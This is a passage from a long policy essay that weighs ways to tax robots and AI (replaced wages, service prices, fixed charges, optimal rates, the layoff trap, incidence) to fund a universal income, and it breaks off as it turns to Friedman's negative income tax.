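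| Measure | Tax | Cost of the house with tax | Tax if the robots' price falls to $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced wage | $100,000 | $240,000 | $100,000 |
| Price of the service | $10,000 | $150,000 | $1,000 |
| Price minus running costs | about $0 | about $140,000 | about $0 |
| Fixed charge per hour | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |

The third row is zero because companies that rent out similar robots undercut one another until the price barely covers their costs, leaving no margin to tax. A company with a patent or a much better robot could keep a margin. If it charged $40,000 and spent $25,000, it would owe $3,750. A tax on the margin can raise money from companies with little competition, but almost none from machine work that has become cheap and common.

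The last column matters most for Ellison's plan. In it, the tax loses nine-tenths of its revenue because its base, like the token surcharge's, is tied to the price of machine work and shrinks as that work gets cheaper.

A tax on the replaced wage avoids this problem, and the buyer of the house still saves more than half of the original $500,000.

Revenue from the fixed charge doesn't fall when prices fall, as long as the robots work the same number of hours. If they learn to build the same amount in half the time, the revenue halves. The charge doesn't depend on what the work is worth, so an hour of robot surgery is taxed the same as an hour of robot sweeping.

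Fixed charges are even harder to set for AI software. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes, who argues that the price of a token has fallen roughly 200-fold a year. After another year at that rate, a charge fixed at 25% of today's price would be 50 times the price of the token. A charge that stayed at 25% of the current price would instead collect one two-hundredth as much per token.

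Taxing computation instead of tokens also has a drawback, because a more efficient model is taxed less for the same work. Irwin and colleagues describe a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer later halves the computation needed to produce those tokens, the tax also halves, although the model displaces just as much human work. Gordon and Patel similarly note that more efficient training shrinks the base of a compute tax.

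### Estimating a wage that nobody earns

Only the replaced wage stays close to the value of the work, but unlike the other three measures, it does not appear on an invoice or a meter.

Xavier Oberson, who teaches tax law at the University of Geneva, has argued for taxing robots since 2016. In the OECD Yearbook's *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps* (2017), he suggested an income tax on the "imputed hypothetical salary" that robots should receive for equivalent human work. Imputed income is income that the law treats a taxpayer as having, even when no money changes hands. He also suggested a simpler alternative, a lump sum that roughly reflects the ability to pay.

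His definition is somewhat ambiguous. In an essay in *The Taxation of Robots* (Durán-Cabré, Daubanes and colleagues, 2019), Oberson describes the tax base as the savings on salaries a company would otherwise have paid. If that means the full $400,000 of wages, the tax on the house is $100,000. If the builder may subtract the $40,000 paid for the robots, the saving is $360,000 and the tax is $90,000. A tax on the net saving would have the unusual advantage that its base grows as machines get cheaper. If the robots cost $4,000, it would raise $99,000.

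Oberson's precedent is a Swiss income tax on the rent homeowners would have to pay to live in their own homes. In return, they can deduct mortgage interest and maintenance, as the Swiss government's *Federal Decree on Cantonal Property Taxes on Second Homes* explains. According to UBS's *How does the imputed rental value work*, the Federal Supreme Court requires a value of at least 60% of the market rent, and each canton otherwise makes its own rules. If American states had the same freedom in valuing builders' wages, the tax on the house could be anywhere from $60,000 to $100,000.

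Switzerland will stop taxing imputed rent from 2029, after voters cleared the way in September 2025, Swissinfo's *Swiss imputed rental value to be abolished in 2029* reports. The government turned down the alpine cantons' request to wait at least another year. The repeal is awkward for Oberson's example, but it is better evidence of whether voters will accept such a tax than of whether officials can run one, since they ran this one for decades.

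The bigger difference is that Swiss officials can look up what tenants pay for similar homes. Once robots build nearly all houses, officials will have few bricklayers' wages to look up. Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, considered using the displaced worker's last annual income instead. In Silvia Merler's summary, he argued that any such reference salary is partly arbitrary and that companies would fight the tax office over it. He also saw no consistent reason to tax a robot but not the mechanical tools it operates.

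A published wage schedule would prevent many of these disputes. The government could set a standard labor value for building a square meter of wall or cleaning a hotel room, based on wages in the last years when people commonly did the work, and raise it each year with average pay. That would probably work for routine physical jobs. But after 20 or 30 years, the schedule would barely reflect any actual labor market, and every industry would lobby to lower its own figures.

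### Telling a robot from other equipment

A schedule still has to define the machines it covers. In *The Taxation of Robots*, José María Durán-Cabré asks whether a simple computer should count as a robot. In the same collection, the economist Uwe Thuemmel writes that any division of machinery into robots and non-robots will "always be somewhat arbitrary" and would probably distort companies' choices. For example, warehouses will install more conveyor belts if self-steering forklifts are taxed and conveyor belts aren't.

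*A Taxing Dilemma* (Kovacev, 2020) illustrates the pitfalls of a robot tax with legislatures' attempts to draft one. Kovacev, a tax lawyer, remains skeptical in Miller & Chevalier's *Robert Kovacev Discusses AI Tax Proposal in Tax Notes*. He calls worry about unemployment reasonable but says a tax on robots or AI would be so hard to write and enforce that governments should look for other remedies.

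In a later article on taxing AI, Oberson writes that it makes no difference whether AI runs in a computer, a network or an industrial robot. He thinks the test should be its autonomy, which he defines as the ability to process, plan and act on its own. A company could then not avoid the tax by moving the same work from a robot to a program. But the definition does not settle how much autonomy is enough, such as whether to count a thermostat, which acts on its own but hardly plans, or a navigation app, which plans a route but leaves the driving to a person.

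Technical thresholds are no more reliable. Faivre and Cen consider defining AI by its architecture, its size or the computation used to train it, and conclude that most of these definitions are brittle. Companies can relabel a system or change it slightly so that it falls just outside the definition. A tax on companies that count as AI firms would also encourage them to split up so that only one part is taxed.

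They offer two ways around the problem. The simpler one is to tax something already measured, such as profits, spending on AI services or a data center's electricity. Officials wouldn't have to decide what AI is, but the tax base would shrink as in the house example, or the tax would fall on activity that has nothing to do with jobs. The more inventive one is for the law to treat a product as AI if the company markets it as AI. This would discourage exaggerated claims and might work for a small levy, but at 25%, companies would stop calling the product AI and sell it as "smart software" instead.

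### Work without a human predecessor

A company that has used robots from its first day has no former employees whose wages could serve as a reference. Oberson's version works better here than Varoufakis's because it bases the tax on what people would earn for equivalent work, even if no one at the company ever did it. Under it, a new robotic warehouse would owe the same tax as an old one that had replaced its packers with robots.

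The method overstates lost wages when AI does work that people would never have done. Suppose a bank uses AI to read ten million old loan files. At five minutes a file, clerks would need about 833,000 hours, which would cost $25 million at $30 an hour. A 25% tax on the replaced wage would be $6.25 million. But no bank would have spent $25 million on this work. It would have checked a small sample or left the files in storage, so hardly any wages were lost.

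This problem arises even in Ellison's house example. If houses cost $240,000 instead of $500,000, people will order more of them, and builders will owe $100,000 on houses that nobody would have commissioned at the old price. The best available remedy is Oberson's lump sum, set well below the full wage for such work. It would avoid absurd bills like the bank's, but it would turn the replaced wage into another fixed charge, as weakly linked to value as the others.

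### Work shared with a person

Most office AI does only part of a job, so Kidd leaves it out of his task tax. Julien Daubanes and Pierre-Yves Yanni, economists who also contributed to *The Taxation of Robots*, point out that most jobs mix easily automated tasks with others that need judgment or social skill. A tax on robots would require an estimate of how much each machine replaces people and how much it helps them.

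Suppose two law firms each employ ten paralegals at $60,000 a year and buy the same AI software for $50,000 a year, which doubles what a paralegal can do. One firm keeps all ten and takes on twice as many cases. The other keeps its caseload and dismisses five. If the tax covers only lost jobs, the first firm owes nothing and the second owes 25% of the $300,000 it no longer pays in salaries, or $75,000. If the tax covers all equivalent human work, the first firm owes $150,000, twice as much as the second, even though it dismissed nobody, because its software does the work of ten extra paralegals. Under a 25% tax on the software's price, each firm would owe $12,500.

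Greg Casar's bill in Congress leans toward taxing lost jobs. Its co-sponsor Sara Jacobs told Leddy that it would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts". Faivre and Cen likewise suggest an exemption or credit for AI that assists workers. Such an exemption makes sense for the first law firm, but applying it to the second again requires establishing why that firm cut its staff.

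Law scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider propose an extra tax on companies whose profits are unusually high compared with what they pay their employees, to replace the payroll taxes those companies avoid. Companies already report profit and payroll, so nobody would have to examine individual jobs or define a robot. Others have suggested comparing sales with the number of employees, but that would penalize discount stores, which sell a great deal at thin margins.

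This is probably the easiest of the tax-law remedies to administer, and it might work while some companies in an industry automate and others don't. But the comparison depends on what is normal for the industry. Once every builder uses robots, a tiny payroll is normal, and the tax office would have to keep using a standard from years earlier. A company could also change its ratio by moving staff to or from a contractor. And in the house example, competition has already eliminated the profit the tax depends on.

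### Systems that companies build themselves

A builder that owns its robots pays nobody for their work, so there is no service price to tax. When two companies in the same group trade with each other, tax law generally requires them to use the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on. A government could value a builder's own robots in the same way, at the going rental rate. This would work for common machines with an active rental market, but not for a robot that a company designed for its own factory.

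The problem is more serious for software. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on buying access to AI models would encourage companies to develop their own. They hope a low rate would prevent this, since building AI from scratch is expensive. But a company can download an existing model and run it on its own machines. A 25% tax on $10 million a year of AI services would cost a company $2.5 million, enough to pay several engineers to run a downloaded model instead.

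Irwin and colleagues treat models that companies host themselves as an unsolved problem. They propose research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how a chip is used. A register could help officials find large private data centers, but it would not help much with small models that run on ordinary office computers. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't tell officials whether it was used to replace a clerk or to render a film.

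Faivre and Cen suggest also taxing the use of data centers, including a company's use of its own. Since a company does not bill itself, this tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit of computation. It would close much of the loophole, but it would mean returning to a measure that does not reflect the value of the work.

### Who should pay

In the house example, a leasing company might own the robots, a builder might use them, and a cloud company might run the AI model that directs them. Lawmakers would have to decide which company owes the tax and which sends it to the government, and these could be different companies. The leasing company could collect the tax from the builder and send it in, as a shop does with the sales tax its customers pay.

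Taxing the owner suits physical robots. Governments could register them like cars, an option Oberson mentions, and the owner would normally know how many hours each one ran. But a leasing company may not know whether a robot replaced a bricklayer or a night guard, so it can't easily report the replaced wage. The owner of an AI model knows even less about what thousands of customers do with it.

The user knows what job the machine did. It also files payroll reports, which inspectors could compare with its output. But a robot's hypothetical salary would be hard to verify, because no second person reports it the way a worker reports a wage. There are also millions of users, many of them small businesses. A legislature could exempt small companies, as Irwin and colleagues suggest for their token tax, although large ones might then route work through small subsidiaries.

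A few big cloud providers are much easier to supervise. In the scheme designed by Irwin and colleagues, the cloud provider would collect a percentage of what the AI company bills for tokens, and check the count in up to three stages:

1. It would test the reported count from outside the model, using its own logs.
2. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use for that type of model and that language, since the same sentence can need more tokens in one language than in another.
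3. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings.

The paper acknowledges that reliable methods for the first two stages do not exist yet, so for now every audit would need the third. An AI company could conceal the tokens a model uses while reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Some cloud providers also sell their own AI, so they would be checking themselves. But because the tax is a percentage of the bill, the tax office can make a simpler check by comparing the AI company's records with the customer's. Companies deduct AI bills from their taxable profit, which gives them a reason to report the bills in full.

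Oberson thinks the AI system itself might eventually become the taxpayer. It would need autonomy, its own property, a means of identification and human control. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (2021) also lists AI as a possible taxable subject. Taxing the system itself would add little for now, because any money in its account would come from the company behind it, which could leave the account empty.

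For Ellison's purposes, the machine's user is the best choice to pay the tax on physical work, because only the user can report the wage the machine replaced. For purchased software, the seller or cloud provider should collect the tax on the user's behalf, which means accepting the price of the service as the tax base. But Ellison could not adopt the token tax as designed, because it would exempt business purchases.

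### Work done abroad

Taxing the user also solves part of the cross-border problem. If an American insurer's claims software runs in a foreign data center, the insurer is still in the United States and can be taxed there. The seller can also collect the tax by adding it at checkout, as Faivre and Cen note sellers already do for taxes on digital services outside the United States. The United States has no national value-added tax, so it would have to build much of this system.

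Profits are harder to tax. Suppose the company that leases robots to the builder pays a foreign firm $15,000 of its $40,000 for the robots' control software. That license fee counts as a cost, so the leasing company reports no profit, and the profit appears abroad. In Wossnig's simulated economy, corporate taxes, robot taxes and token taxes largely fail to capture such payments. A tax on the foreign firm's local revenue does capture them, as does a withholding tax, which the local company deducts before it sends the money. A 25% withholding tax on the license fee would raise $3,750.

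The remedy is sound in principle, and it matters more to countries that import AI than to the United States, where many of AI's owners live. But many tax treaties limit or forbid withholding on license fees, and Oberson expects that treaty rules would have to change if robots became taxable. Political pressure is another obstacle. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies' local revenue. They suggest that countries act in groups, which might protect the European Union, but a small country acting alone would be in a weak position.

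Production can also move abroad. A foreign factory can use robots to make a house's walls, roof and kitchen, then ship them in parts. The builder would then record most of the $400,000 of replaced labor as "materials". An insurer can likewise hire a foreign contractor to handle claims, and the contractor need not state on the invoice whether people or machines did the work. To tax such imports fairly, customs officers would need to know how much machine labor went into every wall panel and insurance claim.

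A value-added tax avoids that question because it applies to the full value of an import, whether people or machines produced it. This is one reason to take the International Monetary Fund's position seriously. According to Wossnig, the IMF declined in 2024 to single out AI and favored broader taxes on capital or consumption. At 25%, a value-added tax on the robot-built house would be $35,000, more than three times what a tax on the robots' price would raise. But the same tax on a house built by people would be $125,000, most of it on human labor, which Ellison wanted governments to stop taxing.

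## Setting the rate: what a tax on automation does to investment and wages

The 25% rate in the house examples was only a round number. Most economists who have calculated a tax rate for robots put it at a few percent of a robot's price, and some expect the best rate to fall to zero within decades. One recent paper supports a far higher tax. All of this work responds to an older argument that governments should not tax machines at all.

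### The case for a zero rate

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved the production efficiency theorem. Nearly all taxes discourage something useful, such as working or buying things. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that even a government limited to such taxes should tax what people earn and consume, not the goods companies use to make other goods. A robot that lays bricks helps a company build a house, so under the theorem the right tax on the robot is zero.

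Suppose a builder can rent a bricklaying robot for $30 an hour or hire a bricklayer who does the same work for $35. A 25% tax raises the robot's price to $37.50, so the builder hires the bricklayer. The wall is the same, the government collects nothing from the robot tax, and the bricklayer can't do another job worth $35 an hour. If the government taxes the finished house instead, the builder still rents the robot, and each hour of bricklaying leaves $5 more to distribute.

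This reasoning depends on the bricklayer finding another job at similar pay. If the bricklayer would instead be unemployed for a long time, the tax wastes much less and might do some good. Several arguments for a robot tax start from that possibility.

The theorem also requires a government that can set a separate tax rate for each kind of work. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) explains that people in different occupations would then pay different rates even if they earned the same. For example, a bookkeeper whose work a machine can do might owe less than a nurse, although both earn $60,000. Income taxes don't normally vary by occupation. A government that can't help the bookkeeper this way may have a reason to make the machine more expensive.

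### Taxing robots to narrow pay gaps

In a paper revised in 2020, Rebelo and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Robots can replace routine workers, such as clerks, but they make non-routine workers, such as engineers, more productive. As robots get cheaper, clerks' wages fall and engineers' wages rise.

The government would like to help the clerks, but it can see only what people earn, not their abilities or hours. Say a clerk earns $25 an hour and makes $1,000 in a 40-hour week. An engineer on $50 an hour can make the same $1,000 in 20 hours. If the government is very generous to people who earn $1,000 a week, some engineers will cut their hours to collect the help too, so it has to limit how much it gives.

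A robot tax eases this problem by narrowing the pay gap. If it raises the clerk's wage to $26 and lowers the engineer's to $49, the engineer must work more than 21 hours to match the clerk's weekly pay. The engineer then has less reason to cut hours, and the government can afford to give clerks more.

The tax still causes the kind of waste that Diamond and Mirrlees warned about, but a small tax causes very little. In the simplest version of the model, the tax multiplies non-routine workers' contribution to net output by (τ + α) / [α(1 + τ)^(1/α)], where τ is the tax rate and α is those workers' share of income. With no tax, this equals 1. At α = 0.48, the figure the economists use for the United States, a 5% tax reduces that contribution by about 0.25% and a 25% tax reduces it by about 4.5%. The waste is more than 17 times as large at five times the rate, so the best rate is low.

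To estimate the best robot tax, Rebelo and colleagues built a larger model in which people choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it during their 40-year careers. They matched it to US data from 1987 to 2017 on the pay gap and the share of workers in each group. In the model, the best tax is 5.1% for the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% for the next, 0.6% for the one after that, and zero from then on. They estimate that existing US taxes on equipment already amounted to a robot tax of 1.8% after the 2017 tax reform.

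The tax fades over time and is no longer needed once the older generation retires, because it exists to help people who chose routine work before they knew how cheap robots would become. Younger people can still choose other work, and generous support for routine workers would give them less reason to. Under the best plan, 88% of new workers choose non-routine jobs in the first decade, compared with 71% under current law.

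With faster progress, the best tax is barely higher and doesn't last as long. If robot prices fall as quickly as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, the best rate is 5.7% in the first decade and 0.2% in the second. This fits poorly with Ellison's proposal, because he expects the shift he predicts to take more than a decade and wants the tax to be permanent.

The gains are modest as well. Older workers in routine jobs gain as much as 2.2% of their consumption, and older workers in non-routine jobs lose about as much. Society gains the equivalent of 0.21%. The promise to end the tax is also hard to keep, because every later government will have its own older workers in routine jobs and be tempted to tax robots again to help them.

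Rebelo and colleagues reject Bill Gates's argument that the tax should replace lost payroll taxes, because automation increases total tax revenue in their model. This result follows from the model's assumptions that engineers always remain essential and that every young person can become one at some cost.

Uwe Thuemmel found even less to gain from taxing robots, and doubted that anyone could cleanly separate them from other machinery. In *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), he calculates that governments should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. A subsidy can narrow pay gaps if robots replace people in the middle of the pay scale and raise demand for worse-paid manual workers. In a 2018 version of the paper, the best US tax was positive but became negligible as robots got cheaper.

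The two versions differ on how the rate should change as prices fall, but in both the benefit is tiny. Thuemmel found that adjusting the income tax achieves most of the possible improvement, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Taxing robots?*, he does not recommend a robot tax.

### Calculating a rate from wage data

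These models need detailed assumptions about which workers robots replace. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid most of them by starting from what robots have measurably done to wages. In simplified form, their formula is:

robot tax rate = income tax rate × (total wages ÷ spending on robots) × how strongly people's work responds to pay × how much an extra robot widens pay gaps

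They calculate this at each level of pay and add up the results. The calculation includes the income tax rate because wider pay gaps change how much people work, which reduces income tax revenue. The robot tax charges the robot's buyer for that loss.

To estimate the effect on wages, Costinot and Werning used a study of American industrial robots by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. According to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), the study found that from 1990 to 2007 each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%, and each robot in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers. The April 2022 version of Costinot and Werning's paper puts the best tax rate at 3.78% to 6.42% of a robot's price. Dizikes, writing for MIT's news office when the paper was about to appear in a journal, gives 1% to 3.7%. Both ranges are far below what Gates or Ellison would need. Werning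 says people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

Evidence on factory robots from before 2007 is a poor guide to the effects of AI that handles insurance claims. If AI widens pay gaps much more than those robots did, the formula gives a higher rate. But spending on AI is also much larger, and because the formula divides by spending, it gives a lower rate for the same effect on wages. Costinot and Werning show, in a simple example, that the best rate can fall as machines improve, even while inequality grows, because one more robot makes little difference to wages once an economy has plenty.

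The income tax rate is the part of the formula that most undermines Ellison's proposal. If Congress stopped taxing work, that rate would be zero, and so would the robot tax. A government that cared about inequality could still justify a robot tax under a second formula in the paper, which gives more weight to gains for the poor than to gains for the rich. Even so, Costinot and Werning argue that changing the income tax may do much more good, and Ellison would give up that tool for reducing inequality and rely on the robot tax instead.

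### Does the law already favor machines?

The Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, opposes special taxes on AI for reasons similar to Diamond and Mirrlees's. In the article against an "apocalypse clause", Muresiano and the foundation's president, Daniel Bunn, argue for simple rules, low rates, broad tax bases and no penalties for investment, whatever the technology. They point out that the early United States taxed imports and particular goods because officials could collect those taxes at ports and distilleries. Better technology later allowed governments to tax incomes and consumption broadly, a trend that a tax on tokens or computing power would reverse.

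They also doubt that the emergency is real. American employers hired about 63 million people in 2025, and about as many left their jobs, so layoff announcements are a poor guide to the labor market. Labor-saving machines could lead to a four-day week instead of unemployment. If AI companies do become enormously profitable, governments will collect a share through existing taxes. Investors will owe capital gains tax when they sell, and data centers already pay enough property tax in Loudoun County, Virginia, to help lower residents' bills.

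This is a good argument against taxing AI on the basis of a forecast, but a weaker plan for what to do if the forecast comes true. The hiring figures come from an economy in which people who lose jobs can still find others, and no existing tax gives employers a reason to offer a four-day week at full pay. And owners pay capital gains tax only when they choose to sell.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that declining to add a tax on machines is not neutral, because capital is already taxed more lightly than labor, which leads companies to automate too much. Rebelo and colleagues report their estimate that the effective tax rate on income from equipment and software was about 10% before the 2017 reform and 5% after it. By comparison, the $60,000 worker from the first example costs an employer $64,590, of which $14,200, or 22%, goes to the Treasury.

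Such a difference can reverse the conclusion of the bricklayer example. If 22% of the bricklayer's $35 an hour is tax, the work itself costs $27.30. The robot costs $30, and little of that is tax. The builder would choose the bricklayer if neither were taxed, but the tax system makes the robot cheaper. A robot tax would lead the builder back to the bricklayer, who costs less before tax.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that replacing the US tax system of the 2010s with the best taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by 4.02% and labor's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. This reform would not require a tax on automation. If it isn't feasible, smaller reforms would still raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, and in that case adding a tax on automation would help.

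The policy brief *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) argues that the last tasks a company automates save it little money, but people still lose their jobs. A tax can prevent this low-saving automation without stopping automation that saves a lot, such as Kidd's hotel robot.

The Tax Foundation's side disputes this. Michel, as noted earlier, denies that the tax code favors capital at all, and if he is right, the employment gains largely disappear. Even if Acemoglu and colleagues are right, their work supports only part of Ellison's plan, because cutting taxes on labor would correct the bias by itself. Ellison would also tax machines, and once the bricklayer's work is tax-free at $27.30, that tax would discourage the use of machines even where they are cheaper.

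### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) offers a different argument for taxing automation. Workers are also customers, and they spend less when they are laid off. The company that lays them off keeps all the savings but bears only part of the lost sales, because its competitors lose sales too.

This example uses a $60,000 wage and the paper's illustrative values. Seven equal companies compete in an industry. AI can do a job for $18,000 a year, so a company saves $42,000 a year on each job it automates. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and is $42,000 a year worse off. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $21,000 a year in sales. The company that automated the job loses a seventh of that, or $3,000, and its six competitors together lose the other $18,000.

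Suppose the yearly cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to automate to $60,000 for the hardest. Before that cost, each automated job gains the company $42,000 minus $3,000, or $39,000 a year. The company therefore automates every job for which that cost is below $39,000, which is 65% of its jobs.

If the seven companies decided together, they would count the full $21,000 of lost sales. Each automated job would then be worth only $21,000 to them, and they would stop after automating 35% of jobs. Each company would make $3,675 more profit per original job than with no automation. Acting separately, they make only $975 more, and nearly twice as many workers lose their jobs.

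Knowing this doesn't help the companies. A company that stopped at 35% on its own would give up savings and still lose sales because of its competitors' layoffs. Automating 65% is its best choice whatever the others do, so it would have a reason to break any voluntary agreement. More competition makes the problem worse, whereas a monopoly would stop at 35% because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

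If AI improves enough to produce more than the worker it replaces, each company hopes to win customers from the others by automating faster. When they all do it, none gains market share, but the workers have still lost their jobs.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others, as a carbon tax does. In the example, the tax is $18,000 a year for each automated job, the amount competitors lose. The company's gain from automating a job then falls from $39,000 to $21,000, and the company stops automating at 35% of its jobs. In general, the tax equals λ(1 − η)w(1 − 1/N), where λ is the share of income workers spend in the industry, η is the share of lost pay they recover, w is the wage and N is the number of companies.

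A basic income leaves the company's decision unchanged. If the government pays everyone $12,000 a year, people spend more and every company sells more. But a company gets those extra sales whether or not it automates the next job. Automating that job is still worth $39,000 before the cost of fitting in the AI, so the company still stops at 65%. A percentage tax on profits also leaves the decision unchanged, because it shrinks the gains and losses from automating in the same proportion.

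Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't oppose a basic income. They say it would raise living standards and work alongside the tax, and they warn against applying their result to every basic income design. Payments specifically to displaced workers do reduce the problem, because they replace some of the workers' lost spending. If displaced workers recovered 90% of their pay instead of 30%, the right tax would fall from $18,000 to about $2,600. By this logic, the negative income tax that Ellison mentioned would reduce the problem more than an equal payment to everyone, since a person's payment would grow when they lost their wage.

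The tax base also matters. A tax on the replaced wage charges a company for each job it automates, as the remedy requires, but a tax on the machine's profit margin would leave the layoff trap in place.

Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, supports the automation tax but disagrees with the paper's treatment of basic income. He regards basic income as a dividend owed to everyone, because everyone, living or dead, helped create what AI learned from. A payment justified that way doesn't have to slow automation to be worthwhile, so this part of his argument is compatible with the paper's result.

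Ellison would also let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices, or a "Displacement Dividend" for workers they let go. The shorter week fits the model well, since people who keep their full pay keep spending. The exemption for lower prices could make the tax ineffective. Competition will often force prices down anyway, as in Ellison's house example, and a company could then claim the exemption for cuts it had to make. Lower prices also don't give the displaced worker a new income.

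The layoff trap comes from a very simple model with one industry, one period and identical companies. In the basic version, owners spend none of their extra profits in the industry. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let them spend some, the problem shrinks but usually remains. The model has no central bank, which would normally cut interest rates when spending fell, and no new investment that might employ the people who lost their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also measure gains in dollars, which they admit understates the benefit to consumers when better AI lowers prices, as with Ellison's cheap houses.

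Falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap. In March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that too few workers had yet been displaced for this effect to be visible. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the model would justify subsidizing automation instead of taxing it.

### The rates applied to Ellison's house

The table applies these rates to the house that robots build for $40,000, replacing $400,000 of human labor. It treats the $40,000 as the price of the robots.

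| Calculation | Best rate | Tax on the house |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues, decade from 2018 | 5.1% of the robots' price | $2,040 |
| Rebelo and colleagues, decade from 2038 | 0.6% of the robots' price | $240 |
| Costinot and Werning, April 2022 version | 3.78% to 6.42% of the robots' price | $1,512 to $2,568 |
| Costinot and Werning, as reported by Dizikes | 1% to 3.7% of the robots' price | $400 to $1,480 |
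| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, illustrative values | 30% of the replaced wage | $120,000 |

The last figure is about 60 times the first, partly because it applies to a wage ten times as large as the robots' price. The lower rates also come from models in which most redistribution happens through the income tax and displaced workers can generally find other work, while the highest comes from a model in which displaced workers recover only 30% of their pay.

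None of these economists based the rate on how much money a universal income needs. The rates in the first four rows would raise very little. The rate in the last row would raise a lot, but it depends on values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose for illustration, and the tax would shrink if displaced workers found new work.

### Who ends up paying

The company that sends in a tax may not be the one that loses money, because it can charge customers more or pay its workers or suppliers less. Economists call the final division of the loss the incidence of the tax.

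Under a 25% tax on the replaced wage, the builder of Ellison's house pays the government $100,000. If many companies rent out similar robots, the rental price is already close to cost and can't fall much to offset the tax. Competing builders have no spare profit to absorb it either, so the price of the house rises from $140,000 to $240,000, and the buyer bears the whole tax.

Now suppose a single company owns the only robots that can build a house. It can charge the builder almost $400,000, because a human crew costs $400,000. With the tax, the builder will pay the robot company no more than $300,000. The house costs $500,000 with or without the tax, so the robot company bears the whole tax.

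Ellison's forecast of cheap houses assumes the competitive case, in which customers pay the tax through higher prices. Families would therefore give back some of their universal income, and the owners of the machines would also pay mostly as consumers. The plan could still reduce inequality. If the tax made up the same share of every price, a household that spent $500,000 a year would pay ten times as much tax as one that spent $50,000, and both would receive the same payment.

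Workers can also gain or lose. In the simple version of Rebelo and colleagues' model, a company will never pay a clerk more than a robot costs, so the robot's price including tax sets the clerk's wage. A 5% robot tax raises clerks' wages by 5% and lowers engineers' wages by about the same percentage, because engineers have fewer robots to work with. Robot makers bear none of the tax because they earn no extra profit and respond by making fewer robots.

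The result is different for machines that companies have already bought. A company can't undo last year's purchase of a $1 million robot, so an unexpected tax lowers the robot's value and the company takes the loss. A surprise tax therefore raises money without preventing those purchases, but investors will expect another one and demand a higher return before they buy more machines. Some will build their next factory in another country. For that reason, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that countries coordinate, or adjust the tax at the border as some countries do with carbon taxes.

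### When machines do nearly all the work

The economic models mostly describe the present, when machines do some jobs, while Ellison's plan is for a future in which they do most jobs, including surgery.

In Rebelo and colleagues' model, "full automation" means that robots do all the routine work, while people in other occupations still have jobs. The best robot tax is then zero, because no routine workers remain to help. If robots also replaced non-routine workers such as engineers and surgeons, young people would have no safe occupation to train for, so the model can't show that zero would still be the right rate.

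However, if hardly anyone earned a wage, a robot tax could no longer narrow pay gaps by raising some wages relative to others. The 4.02% employment gain that Acemoglu and colleagues expect from better taxes would disappear too. Removing the tax on a bricklayer's work saves the job if the competing robot costs $30 an hour, but not if it costs $2.

The layoff trap may also disappear without helping anyone who has lost a job. If AI becomes almost free, automating a $60,000 job saves $60,000. Subtracting the same $21,000 of lost sales, each automated job is worth $39,000 to the industry as a whole. Once even the hardest job costs less than that to automate, the seven companies would automate everything even if they decided together. A tax could still raise money for displaced workers, but it would no longer correct a mistake by the companies.

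The argument from production efficiency is stronger. A government that needs money still has good reason to tax a finished house rather than the robots that built it, because taxing the robots can push builders toward worse methods. A builder is unlikely to go back to human labor when a human crew costs ten times as much as robots, but taxing only some machines can still distort the choice of which machines to use.

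Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood divide this future into two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood favor consumption taxes as the main source of revenue during this stage. Ellison's world of cheap houses and robot surgery belongs to the same stage, which suggests that a value-added tax would suit it better than a tax on machine labor.

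In the later stage, AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of it to expand themselves. Human consumption becomes too small a share of the economy for taxes on it to raise enough revenue, so governments have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this tax to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value future income compared with income today.

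Suppose a group of AI systems is worth $100 billion and would grow by 10% a year without tax. A yearly tax of 4% of its value collects $4 billion at first and leaves growth of about 6%. A tax of 8% collects $8 billion at first but leaves growth of only about 2%, and after about 18 years it brings in less each year than the lower tax would. A government that had promised everyone a high income from the start would be under pressure to choose 8%, which would leave less money for the people who depended on the payments 20 years later.

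## Paying people through a negative income tax

Any tax on machines needs a separate rule for distributing the money. Ellison cited Milton Friedman, whose negative income tax is one such rule. According to *Welfare without the Welfare State* (Zamora Vargas, 2022), Friedman first drafted it at the US Treasury early in the Second World War, while working on how to tax people whose income varies from year to year. By the late 1940s he saw it as an alternative to welfare programs. Unlike most earlier plans for a guaranteed income, his did not require recipients to work.

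### Friedman's scheme and his reasons

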